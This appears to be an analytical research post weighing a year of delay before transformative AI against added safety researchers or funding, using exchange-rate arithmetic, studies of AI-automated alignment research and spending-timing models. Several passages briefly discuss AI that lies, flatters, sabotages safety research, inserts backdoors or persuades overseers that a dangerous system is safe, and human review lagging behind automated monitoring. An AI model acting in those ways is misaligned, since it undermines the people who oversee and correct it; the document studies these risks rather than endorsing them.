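Political conditions may get better or worse in a year. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) predicted that the Democratic victory in the November 2026 congressional elections would bring more scrutiny of AI. The next presidential election is in 2028, so a one-year change in when TAI arrives could determine which president deals with it. More time to legislate can also produce bad laws. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan depends on trustworthy regulators and could let established companies write rules that keep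 out competitors.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tries to quantify a larger political trade-off by comparing how well the future would go, if AI did not take over, in worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. One danger is extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all of the world's resources. An AI-assisted coup in the United States is more likely if automation arrives suddenly, while a late arrival makes it more likely that China gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that no other country can resist.

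One of the two authors gave guesses that separate these dangers. Multiplying them out gives the following chances of extreme concentration.

| Automated AI research by | After a Chinese advantage | After an American advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% × 50% = 5% | 85% × 22% = 19% | 24% |
| 2035 | 30% × 50% = 15% | 55% × 10% = 5.5% | 20.5% |
| 2045 | 50% × 50% = 25% | 35% × 7% = 2.5% | 27.5% |

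The author's final figures for the danger were 24%, 20% and 25%. On these figures, each extra year lowers the danger by about half a percentage point before 2035 and raises it by about the same amount after. The other author's figures also fall at first, by 0.8 points a year, and then rise by 0.6 points a year.

After also considering wars, pandemics and the values of those in power, the authors estimated that the future would be 29% to 54% better with automation by 2035 than by 2027, and 58% to 93% better than by 2045. They warned that they could easily have favoured 2027 if they had made the estimates on a different day.

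These figures also don't show what would happen if someone delayed TAI. The risk of an American coup is lower in 2035 partly because AI that takes longer to build probably also improves more gradually once research is automated. Delaying TAI doesn't make AI harder to build, so it may bring less of this benefit. But China's chip industry would probably keep growing during a delay. A deliberately added year could therefore be worse politically than the comparison suggests.

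### Time when few people are preparing

Amodei thought that calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to show the behaviour that worries him now, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a good objection to pausing for experiments that need capable models, but a weaker one to pausing for legislation, security or theoretical research, which people could have started without such models.

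Even if hardly anyone is preparing, laws with fixed dates come into force, and businesses and governments learn to use AI. In a field of ten researchers with ten years left, a lost year is worth one researcher under the linear model. If each researcher-year lowers the risk by 1/600 of a percentage point, as in the first example above, and q is still 0.1 points, a year is worth seven researchers. But q would probably be smaller in such a field, because someone has to draft the laws, train the auditors and plan the negotiations.

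A few people may be enough for some of this work. *Ways to buy time*, the 2022 sequel to Larsen and colleagues' post, estimated that one or two highly competent teams could probably organise all the useful meetings between safety researchers and AI developers, while five or more teams could work on demonstrating dangerous behaviour. If nobody does such work, an extra year may do harm. Suppose rivals and attackers gain so much from it that q is −0.05 points. The year is then still worth 57 researchers to a field of 600, but −2 to a field of ten, which would be better off without it.

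## When AI systems do the alignment research

The exchange rates so far count only research by people. AI systems now do some of this work, so how much safety research gets done in a year depends on which year it is and on how much of the AI systems' output people can use.

### Years with and without AI researchers

In 2022, people arguing for end time assumed that AI tools would eventually make alignment researchers 5 to 10 times as productive. In a field of 600 people, a year added while researchers are using such tools would then provide the equivalent of 3,000 to 6,000 researcher-years, compared with 600 for a year added before the tools exist.

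Suppose TAI is ten years away and AI multiplies everyone's output by M in the last two years. Someone who joins now contributes 8 + 2M researcher-years, so the exchange rates are

E = 600 / (8 + 2M) for an early year, and

E = 600M / (8 + 2M) for a late year.

Without AI researchers, M is 1, and an early year and a late year are each worth 60 researchers. If M is 5, an early year is worth 33 researchers and a late year is worth 167. If M is 10, they are worth 21 and 214.

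Speeding up AI today probably brings forward both TAI and the AI systems that can do alignment research, so the field loses an early year, worth 33 added researchers if M is 5. If companies race in the final stage, the field loses a late year, worth 167. A pause at that stage adds late years only if people are allowed to keep using AI for safety research.

### Adding AI output or multiplying it

These figures assume that AI makes every researcher more productive by the same factor. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two simple ways human and AI work might combine. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and people and AI systems each contribute some of it. In the multiplicative model, people direct the AI systems and judge their results, so useful AI output depends on how many people can do this and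 how well they understand the problem.

Suppose the field produces 3,000 researcher-years of work in each of the last two years, and AI systems do 2,400 of them. In the additive model, AI does this much work regardless of who joins. A recruit adds only their own ten years of work, so each of those last two years is worth 300 recruits.

In the multiplicative model, suppose only 60 of the 600 researchers can supervise AI systems well, and each gets 40 researcher-years of usable work from them per year. A recruit who supervises equally well adds 10 + 2 × 40 = 90 researcher-years, so a late year is worth only 33 such recruits.

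| How AI contributes | Researcher-years from one recruit | Value of an early year, in recruits | Value of a late year, in recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI researchers | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| AI output adds to human output | 10 | 60 | 300 |
| AI multiplies everyone's output by five | 18 | 33 | 167 |
| AI output depends on supervisors, and the recruit is one | 90 | 7 | 33 |

At the linear rate, a late year is worth 60 added researchers. When AI systems do research too, it is worth five times that number in the additive model, and about half that number if recruits can supervise. Even in the multiplicative model, a recruit who can't supervise adds only ten researcher-years.

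One reader of the post doubted that supervisors would be scarce for long. The reader expected the main obstacle to be companies' inability to use their most powerful models safely, and recommended working on ways to oversee them, which would help with every other research problem. In the example, a method that let the field use 10% more AI output would add 480 researcher-years over the last two years, as much as 48 ordinary recruits. Another reader found language models useful only for questions the reader could almost answer alone, because otherwise it was impossible to tell a good answer from a convincing bad one. That supports the multiplicative model, at least for the language models of 2025.

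David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a similar view in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026). He predicted that AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He did not expect AI to replace human judgement within 18 months in turning vague worries into precise questions or choosing what to study. He concluded that funders should stop paying for people who mainly carry out experiments and should invest heavily in researchers with good judgement. If he is right, AI will widen the differences in value between recruits.

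### What AI researchers could do in 2026

In two studies from the summer of 2026, researchers gave the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 very different research tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had it train smaller models to stop misbehaving in ten known ways, such as lying under pressure or flattering users. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

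For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and tested each for about half an hour on one chip. They received scores on three to five benchmarks and could see each other's results. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it made the trained model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

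The top method for every failure also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. At about $4 an hour per agent, that search cost about $130, excluding the chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a human researcher's time.

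The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could test and revise their ideas, which the people could not do. The AI result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead is luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than their volunteers.

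Thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This is evidence against the multiplicative model, but only for problems that people have already turned into benchmarks, since people chose the ten failures.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder kind of task. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and chips for experiments to find an answer and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

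The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the human graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak tests. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again, and left more than half of their budgets unspent. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

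Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the core team were publicly sceptical that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledged that this could have influenced the study's design. But the graders complained of poor data and conclusions that did not follow, and those complaints are hard to attribute to bias. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and stronger models have appeared since.

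The two studies suggest that the additive model fits alignment problems with a reliable score, and the multiplicative model fits those without one. The mix matters because the work AI can't do limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). Even if AI did its part instantly, it would have to do 80% of the field's work to make the field five times as productive, and 90% to make it ten times as productive. Nobody has measured how much of alignment research has a reliable score.

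### How much faster research already goes

The best data come from Anthropic and cover AI research as a whole. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude does at least large parts of the task under close direction in more than 90% of the work, but it does none of the work without people. Anthropic based the measure on Slack messages and other internal records.

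If the 26% share of the work took people no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest of the work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how fast the company's models were improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the models' benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

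Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. The estimate also relies on tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders cannot examine much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

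Estimates of individual productivity vary even more. In quick Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In an earlier survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on its contributors merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed the code was as good as before, and others at METR disagreed with him.

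AI progress speeds up less than the workers do, because experiments still need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. If that guess and METR's estimate are both right, Anthropic's researchers may already be near the low end of the range assumed in 2022. None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up alignment research in particular.

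For safety, the two speeds matter relative to each other. Let D be the number of years TAI would take at the old pace, c the speed-up in capabilities research, and s the speed-up in safety research. The time left is D / c years, so a field of R people does

R × D × s / c

researcher-years of work before TAI. With 600 people and D at ten, that is 6,000 if both kinds of research double in speed, exactly as much as without any AI help. If only capabilities research doubles in speed, it is 3,000. If safety research becomes five times as fast while capabilities research doubles, it is 15,000.

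### Which research speeds up first

A January 2026 forecast tried to predict which kinds of AI research AI would first speed up tenfold. The forecaster compared five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research, scoring each from 1 to 10 on seven factors. These were how short the area's tasks are, how routine they are, how much existing material AI could learn from, how good the feedback is, whether progress depends on labour rather than computing power, the risk of sabotage by a misaligned AI, and how much companies would gain from automating the area.

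The forecaster spent about a week on this and combined personal judgements with ratings from three chatbots. Feedback and dependence on labour had the largest weights, 2.5 each out of a total of 8.6. The table shows the scores for these two factors and the overall scores. Higher scores mean AI should speed up an area sooner.

| Research area | Type | Feedback | Depends on labour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
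| Software that lets models act as agents | Capabilities | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Efficiency of training and use | Capabilities | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Training data | Capabilities | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Control of possibly misaligned AI | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
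| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Oversight of AI more capable than people | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Capabilities areas average 6.4 and safety areas 5.2, so the forecaster expected most capabilities research to speed up first. The scores give only an order, so they don't show whether safety research would lag by a month or a decade. The result also depends on the weights, which the forecaster acknowledged being very unsure of. Leaving out feedback narrows the gap to 6.0 against 5.9, and so does doubling the weight on labour.

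The main objections came from one commenter, who thought the forecast should treat sabotage as two separate possibilities. If AI systems are not scheming, safety research might speed up at about the same time as capabilities research. The forecaster halved the weight on this factor and found that the conclusion held even without it. The average scores without the factor, 6.3 and 5.4, support this.

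The commenter also argued that feedback on capabilities will get slower. When an AI can do most tasks that take a week, researchers will need longer tasks to find out whether its successor is better, while many safety experiments can stay short. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might instead improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could test an idea in half an hour, but more serious alignment failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days. Both could be right, in which case whether alignment or capabilities improve faster depends on which kind of test slows down more.

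Another commenter suggested the forecast should consider whether large amounts of mediocre work are useful. A mediocre idea for pre-training has little value, but control researchers can use thousands of mediocre examples of an AI trying to insert a backdoor. The forecaster agreed that this would favour some safety areas but did not expect it to change the overall result.

### Help first or danger first

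The forecaster compared two imaginary futures that differ only in which kind of research speeds up first. In the first, capabilities research becomes ten times as fast in 2030, and safety research does so in 2032. During those two years, AI makes 20 ordinary years of progress while a field of 600 does 1,200 researcher-years of safety work, or 60 for each ordinary year of progress. In the second, safety research speeds up in 2030 and capabilities research in 2032. The field then does 12,000 researcher-years of work during two ordinary years of progress, or 6,000 for each, which is 100 times as much as in the first future.

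It also determines what an acceleration before 2030 brings forward. In the second future, the field loses a year worth 600 researcher-years, but a period that produces 6,000 a year begins sooner. The loss is still real if TAI also comes sooner, but it is small compared with the work that follows. In the first future, an acceleration brings forward the years of very rapid progress, and TAI may arrive before AI can help much with safety. People then have to do nearly all the safety research before those years begin, so later work can't make up for a lost year.

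A late delay can improve the first future if it holds back only capabilities research. The forecaster suggested letting safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. If the model made safety research ten times as fast, a field of 600 researchers would do 500 researcher-years of work in that month. But if safety research has not yet sped up, as the first future assumes, they would do only 50. The benefit of Amodei's proposed waits of 60 to 90 days, which exempt safety work, also depends on whether safety research has sped up.

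People can also try to change the order. The forecaster recommended turning more safety problems into measurable ones, writing detailed research proposals that AI systems could carry out, and building tools to automate safety research. The last of these risks speeding up capabilities research, because similar tools could automate it.

### Computing power and checking

If AI systems do most of the research, the number of people may matter less than how much computing power the systems get. At $4 an hour, 2,000 hours of an agent's work cost $8,000, compared with $250,000 for a researcher-year. If the two were interchangeable, the 600 researcher-years lost if AI arrives a year earlier would cost $4.8 million to replace instead of $150 million. This estimate is far too optimistic for most alignment research, and it leaves out the cost of experiments. But for problems like those Chen and colleagues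 studied, spending on computing power may make up for lost time more cheaply than recruiting.

However, safety researchers may not be able to get the computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Companies that run short have a strong reason to put their own products first. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in one week in July 2026, Anthropic gave safety about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. The company cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power. In the additive model, persuading a company to double that 12% could add as much safety work as hundreds of recruits, without making anyone more productive.

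More computing power helps only if someone can tell which results are right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. Capabilities researchers can usually run a benchmark to see whether a change worked. Alignment researchers can't safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to judge from indirect tests whether it is safe. People are often bad at such judgements, and AI systems trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes that people miss.

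Combining many results is also difficult. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Copies of one AI model share their training and may share blind spots, so a thousand studies by them could provide much less evidence than a thousand independent studies. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but a company might deploy an AI system before that happens.

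There are already signs that people can't keep up. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week for further automated review, and only about 50 reach a person.

Limited checking makes a late year less valuable. In the earlier example, 60 supervisors each got 40 researcher-years of usable work from AI systems per year. If each could check only ten, the field could use only 600 of the 2,400 researcher-years that the AI systems produce, and a late year would supply 1,200 researcher-years instead of 3,000. Doubling the computing power would add nothing, but each additional supervisor would add 30 researcher-years by the time TAI arrives. A late year would therefore be worth 40 additional supervisors. If companies also relied on the unchecked work, some of their gain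 from the extra year would be false confidence.

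## Models that set spending over time

The value of a dollar for safety, like the value of a year, depends on when it comes. Money saved for a decade earns interest, but it is wasted if TAI arrives first. Several models therefore calculate the best amount to spend each year, given a probability for every possible TAI date. These models also give a chance of success for any budget and any set of dates. We can use this to work out what a year is worth, which the models don't give directly, by removing a year and calculating how much money would make up for it.

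*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) has the simplest version. Dickens was deciding how quickly to give away a charitable fund, and he assumed that the money would be useless after TAI and that he should give equal amounts each year until then. He should therefore give 20% of the fund a year if TAI is five years away, or 10% a year if it is ten years away. Someone who thinks the two dates equally likely can put half the money into each plan, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for another five. With a spread of dates around a median of seven years, the rule implies giving about 20% in the first year and less in each later year.

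This rule leaves out what the money achieves. A more ambitious model tries to include it.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagined one funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over the people developing AI, and saves the rest. Three equations describe how money (M), the stock of research (R) and the stock of influence (I) change over time:

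dM/dt = r × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^η_R × R^α_R + λ_R × R

dI/dt = x_I^η_I × I^α_I × c + λ_I × I

Here r is the interest rate, and x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence. The competition factor c falls as more groups try to influence AI developers, so a dollar buys less influence. Cook guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much as in 2015, and that this would eventually fall to 2%. The table explains the other symbols.

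| Symbol | Meaning | Cook's guess | His 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| η_R | Returns to research spending; below 1, each extra dollar in a year adds less | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| η_I | The same for influence | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| α_R | Whether past research makes new research cheaper (positive) or more expensive (negative) | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| α_I | The same for influence | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
| λ_R | Yearly growth of existing research, or decay if negative | −0.03 | −0.2 to −0.01 |
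| λ_I | The same for influence | −0.25 | −3 to −0.15 |

With η_R at 0.3, doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. The parameter α_R is negative if research becomes more serial as it accumulates, and positive if it becomes easier to do in parallel. Cook did not know which effect was stronger, so he set α_R to zero. He thought about each of his guesses for at least five minutes, and about some for only that long.

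Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weight γ sets how much research matters compared with influence, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, enough research can make up for having no influence. If ρ is very negative, preparedness depends almost entirely on whichever is scarcer. Cook chose 0.6 for γ and 0.3 for ρ because he thought that the problem was mainly technical but that solving it in practice required influencing AI developers.

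If TAI arrives at time t, the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve. S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance, and l is the steepness. Extra preparedness helps most near the middle of the curve and very little at either end. The funder then chooses the spending path that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of TAI arriving at time t. The discount rate d, which Cook set at 2% a year, covers other disasters that might make the work pointless before TAI arrives. A computer has to search for the best path, and it doesn't always find it.

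The model can also include a "fire alarm", a warning that TAI is a known, short time away. The funder then spends a fraction of the remaining money on last-minute research and influence, which adds to R and I. U is 36% higher than without an alarm if the funder has six months' warning and spends 10% of the remaining money, and 56% higher with a year's warning and 20% of the money. The main results assume no alarm.

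### How fast the funder should spend

Cook and Corlouer varied the median TAI date and the difficulty of success. The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of capital per year. The figures in brackets are the relative gain in U over spending 4% every year. Where their text gives more than one rate for the same case, the table shows the range.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
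|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. In most cases, the best spending path was 5 to 15% better than spending only the interest. These gains are also relative, so a 30% chance of success would rise to between 31.5% and 34.5%.

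The figures for capital and spending rate are out of date for funders in 2026. Cook and Corlouer put the money available for AI risk at $4 billion, roughly 15% of $32.3 billion in fortunes linked to effective altruism. More than half of that $32.3 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed weeks after they published. Without his fortune, 15% comes to $2.3 billion. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) put safety spending at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and forecast that billions in Anthropic and OpenAI shares would become available soon.

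An earlier model gave much lower spending rates. Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, let a funder choose once per decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when TAI would come or how much research would make it safe. With a median date of 2050, the best rate peaked at about 3% a year. With a median ten years away, it was 5% a year for the first decade. With a median a century away, it was zero for the first 50 years.

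Two assumptions probably explain most of the difference. First, Dickens valued money left over after a safe TAI, while Cook and Corlouer did not. In an earlier draft where Dickens also gave this money no value, he got much higher spending. Second, he assumed that money turns into research instantly at any scale, so waiting and then spending heavily all at once wastes nothing. With η_R at 0.3, spending everything in one year wastes most of the money.

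### Reading off the price of a year

To get an exchange rate between a year and money from such a model, we move every possible TAI date one year earlier, find the best spending path again, and calculate how much extra starting money would return U to its old value.

Cook and Corlouer did not report this calculation, but they describe a stripped-down version of their model that we can solve by hand if the TAI date is known. It has no influence, decay or competition, so spending x a year adds x^η to research each year. With T years left, the best path increases spending at a rate of r / (1 − η) a year, and the research it produces by the time TAI arrives is

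M^η × A(T)^(1−η), where A(T) = (e^(kT) − 1) / k and k = rη / (1 − η).

Losing a year replaces A(T) with the smaller A(T − 1). To produce the same research, the funder has to multiply the starting money by

(A(T) / A(T − 1))^((1−η)/η).

The S-shaped curve doesn't matter here, because the same research gives the same chance of success. The table uses Cook and Corlouer's values for this version, $4 billion of capital and 10% interest. The prices are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.

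| Returns to spending, η | 5 years left | 10 years left | 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $27 billion | $6.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 0.3 (Cook's guess) | $3.1 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 0.6 | $0.9 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.4 billion |

With ten years left and η at 0.3, making up for a lost year takes $1.4 billion, or 35% more capital. Under the linear model, replacing one year of 600 researchers' work costs $150 million. The gap comes partly from the larger budget and partly from diminishing returns, because a funder with less time has to spend more in each remaining year, and the extra dollars achieve little. Varying η alone across Cook's 90% range changes the cost of a lost year with ten years left by a factor of twelve.

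Cook and Corlouer's full model allows another rough check. In its standard case, 10% more starting money raises U from 0.317 to 0.332, so the first percentage point costs about $270 million. If losing a year lowered U by one point, the price of a year would be about $270 million. The $1.4 billion price would correspond to a loss of about five points.

The discount rate also affects this check. If TAI comes a year sooner, there is one less year in which another disaster could strike first. At 2% a year, this alone raises U by about 0.6 points, enough to cancel more than half of a one-point loss. One reader thought 2% was far too high for risks other than AI, and at 0.1% the effect almost disappears.

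In the model, safety spending has no effect on when TAI arrives. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that large safety budgets might draw attention to AI and speed up investment in it, but they did not model this. Anyone who uses the model to judge field-building has to estimate that acceleration separately. In the simplified version with ten years left, adding $400 million to the $4 billion is a net benefit only if it brings TAI forward by less than about four months.

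### Being wrong about the date

The best spending path depends on when TAI arrives, so a funder who is sure of the wrong date loses something even if the date itself doesn't change. Cook (2022) estimated this loss in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, using two sets of dates with medians of 2027 and 2039.

According to his summary, a funder who was nearly certain of the later dates would raise U by 40% by becoming nearly certain of the earlier ones and changing the spending path to match. The opposite change would raise it by 20%. But in his analysis of the results, the largest gains go to people who are wrongly confident in short timelines. The gains are large either way, since in the standard case of the original model, a funder would need nearly 50% more money to raise U by 20%.

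Cook found little or no gain from shifting a funder's confidence in either set of dates by less than ten percentage points, especially if the funder started out undecided. A donor who already gives both sets a serious chance would therefore gain little from a slightly better forecast.

### One funder or many

The most serious criticism came from Philip Trammell, whose research on patient philanthropy Cook and Corlouer had cited. He thought their approach was largely on the right track for someone who could allocate the entire AI safety budget. But a funder who controls only part of it has to consider how others will respond. The problem then becomes a game between funders, which quickly gets too hard to solve as details are added. Trammell had reached different conclusions partly because he had modelled the timing of spending as a simple game.

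A 2026 dispute shows how much other funders can matter. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill argues that large donors should save most of their money until AI systems are rapidly improving AI. He thinks AI investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and that AI workers could do the work that is now hard to hire people for.

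*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that other donors' AI investments will grow just as fast. Suppose a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all giving. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of the total. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, other donors may be giving $1 trillion a year, and the donor's share would be only 1%. The reply recommends that a large donor give 30 to 50% of their budget before the end of 2029, compared with the 5% it attributes to MacAskill. Single-funder models can't represent this argument because they don't include other donors.

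The argument is weaker if impact depends on total safety work rather than the donor's share of it. Even then, other people's later giving makes early money more valuable, because with diminishing returns a dollar does more when few others are spending.

Trammell also found mistakes he considered large enough to make the model's numbers unreliable, although he had only skimmed parts of it. One was that the relative value of spending before and after the fire alarm depends on the units of money. Cook's guesses for η_R are 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. If we measure money in millions, spending $400 million a year produces 400^0.3 = 6.0 units of research a year before the alarm and 400^0.05 = 1.3 after it. If we measure it in billions, the same spending produces 0.4^0.3 = 0.76 before and 0.4^0.05 = 0.96 after, which makes late spending more productive than early spending.

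Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm. The mistake therefore doesn't affect those results, but it could affect the 36% and 56% gains from an alarm. Cook also said that measuring money in millions gives the lower late returns he intended. In future, he planned to use the same exponent before and after the alarm, with a multiplier for the difference. He had not yet worked through Trammell's other corrections. He agreed that the single-funder assumption was a fair concern, but thought it worked well enough because funders who want to prevent an AI catastrophe share a goal.

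Another reader suspected that spending much faster would do harm, perhaps by giving funders a reputation for waste, or that funders were already supporting every worthwhile project. In the model, there is always something useful to buy, though each purchase helps less than the last. If good projects run out, extra money can't make up for a lost year.

### When money and people do most

Cook and Corlouer's second model covers when to use people's time as well as money. It replaces money with a field's capacity, which includes people, skills, trust and funds. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. The field can use up some of its capacity on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. In the model, the field should use up at most about 3% of its capacity a year at the start if the median TAI date is 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10% if it is 2030.

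Dickens got a similar result when a reader asked him about labour. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it would need, that recruiting increased its labour by 20% a year, and that the median TAI date was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit until 2050. Both results depend on growth continuing for decades. The second also implies doing no research before 2050, even though TAI has a substantial chance of arriving by then.

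Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* reaches a different conclusion for people who can already do useful work. It finds that efforts to reduce the risk of an AI takeover probably matter most if AI research becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years. Direct work has the most effect at the shorter end of that range, and funding at the longer end. If little time is left, experienced researchers and policymakers can start immediately, but donors would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well because new organisations and researchers take time to develop. With more time, donors can expand projects gradually and may eventually be able to pay for AI workers.

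Researchers at Forethought expect a future without an AI takeover to go better with automation by 2035 than by 2027. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. They found it plausible that experienced people could have that much more effect on the risk in the 2027 case, but were less convinced that funders could.

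Others think early money is also scarce. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that a dollar spent in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, because political opportunities are closing and young people are choosing careers now. This argument is compatible with Forethought's finding if the early money goes to people who are ready to use it.

The supply of such researchers also limits how many a funder could hire for the dollar price of a year. At $250,000 per researcher-year, $1.4 billion would pay for 5,600 researcher-years, if the funder could find enough people.

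## A worked balance for early field-building

If early efforts to build the safety field also helped create the leading AI companies, they gave the field more researchers but less time. Whether they helped on balance depends on how many fewer researchers the field would have without them, and how much later TAI would come. A simple model can weigh these two effects, but its results are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.

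### The break-even acceleration

Suppose that without field-building, the safety field would have been smaller by a share s throughout its history, and TAI would have come a years later. If the actual field has R0 × e^(gt) researchers after t years, the smaller field has (1 − s) × R0 × e^(gt). Adding up all the research from the distant past until TAI arrives gives

R0 × e^(gT) / g with field-building, and

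(1 − s) × R0 × e^(g(T + a)) / g without it.

These totals are equal when (1 − s) × e^(ga) = 1, so the break-even acceleration is

a* = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / g.

At g = 0.25, a field of half the size takes 2.8 years to double and catch up, so a* is also the number of years by which field-building brought the safety field forward. In terms of research labour alone, field-building is a net gain if it brought the safety field forward by more years than it brought TAI forward.

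If the field has 2,000 researchers when TAI arrives, then at this growth rate it will have done 8,000 researcher-years of work. With s at 0.5, the smaller field would have done only 4,000 by the same date. One more year would have raised its total to about 5,100, so field-building was a clear gain if it brought TAI forward by a year. Four more years would have raised the total to nearly 10,900, more than the actual field's 8,000.

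The table gives a* for three growth rates.

| Growth of the field | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% a year | 1.2 years | 3.6 years | 8.4 years |
| 28% a year (g = 0.25) | 0.9 years | 2.8 years | 6.4 years |
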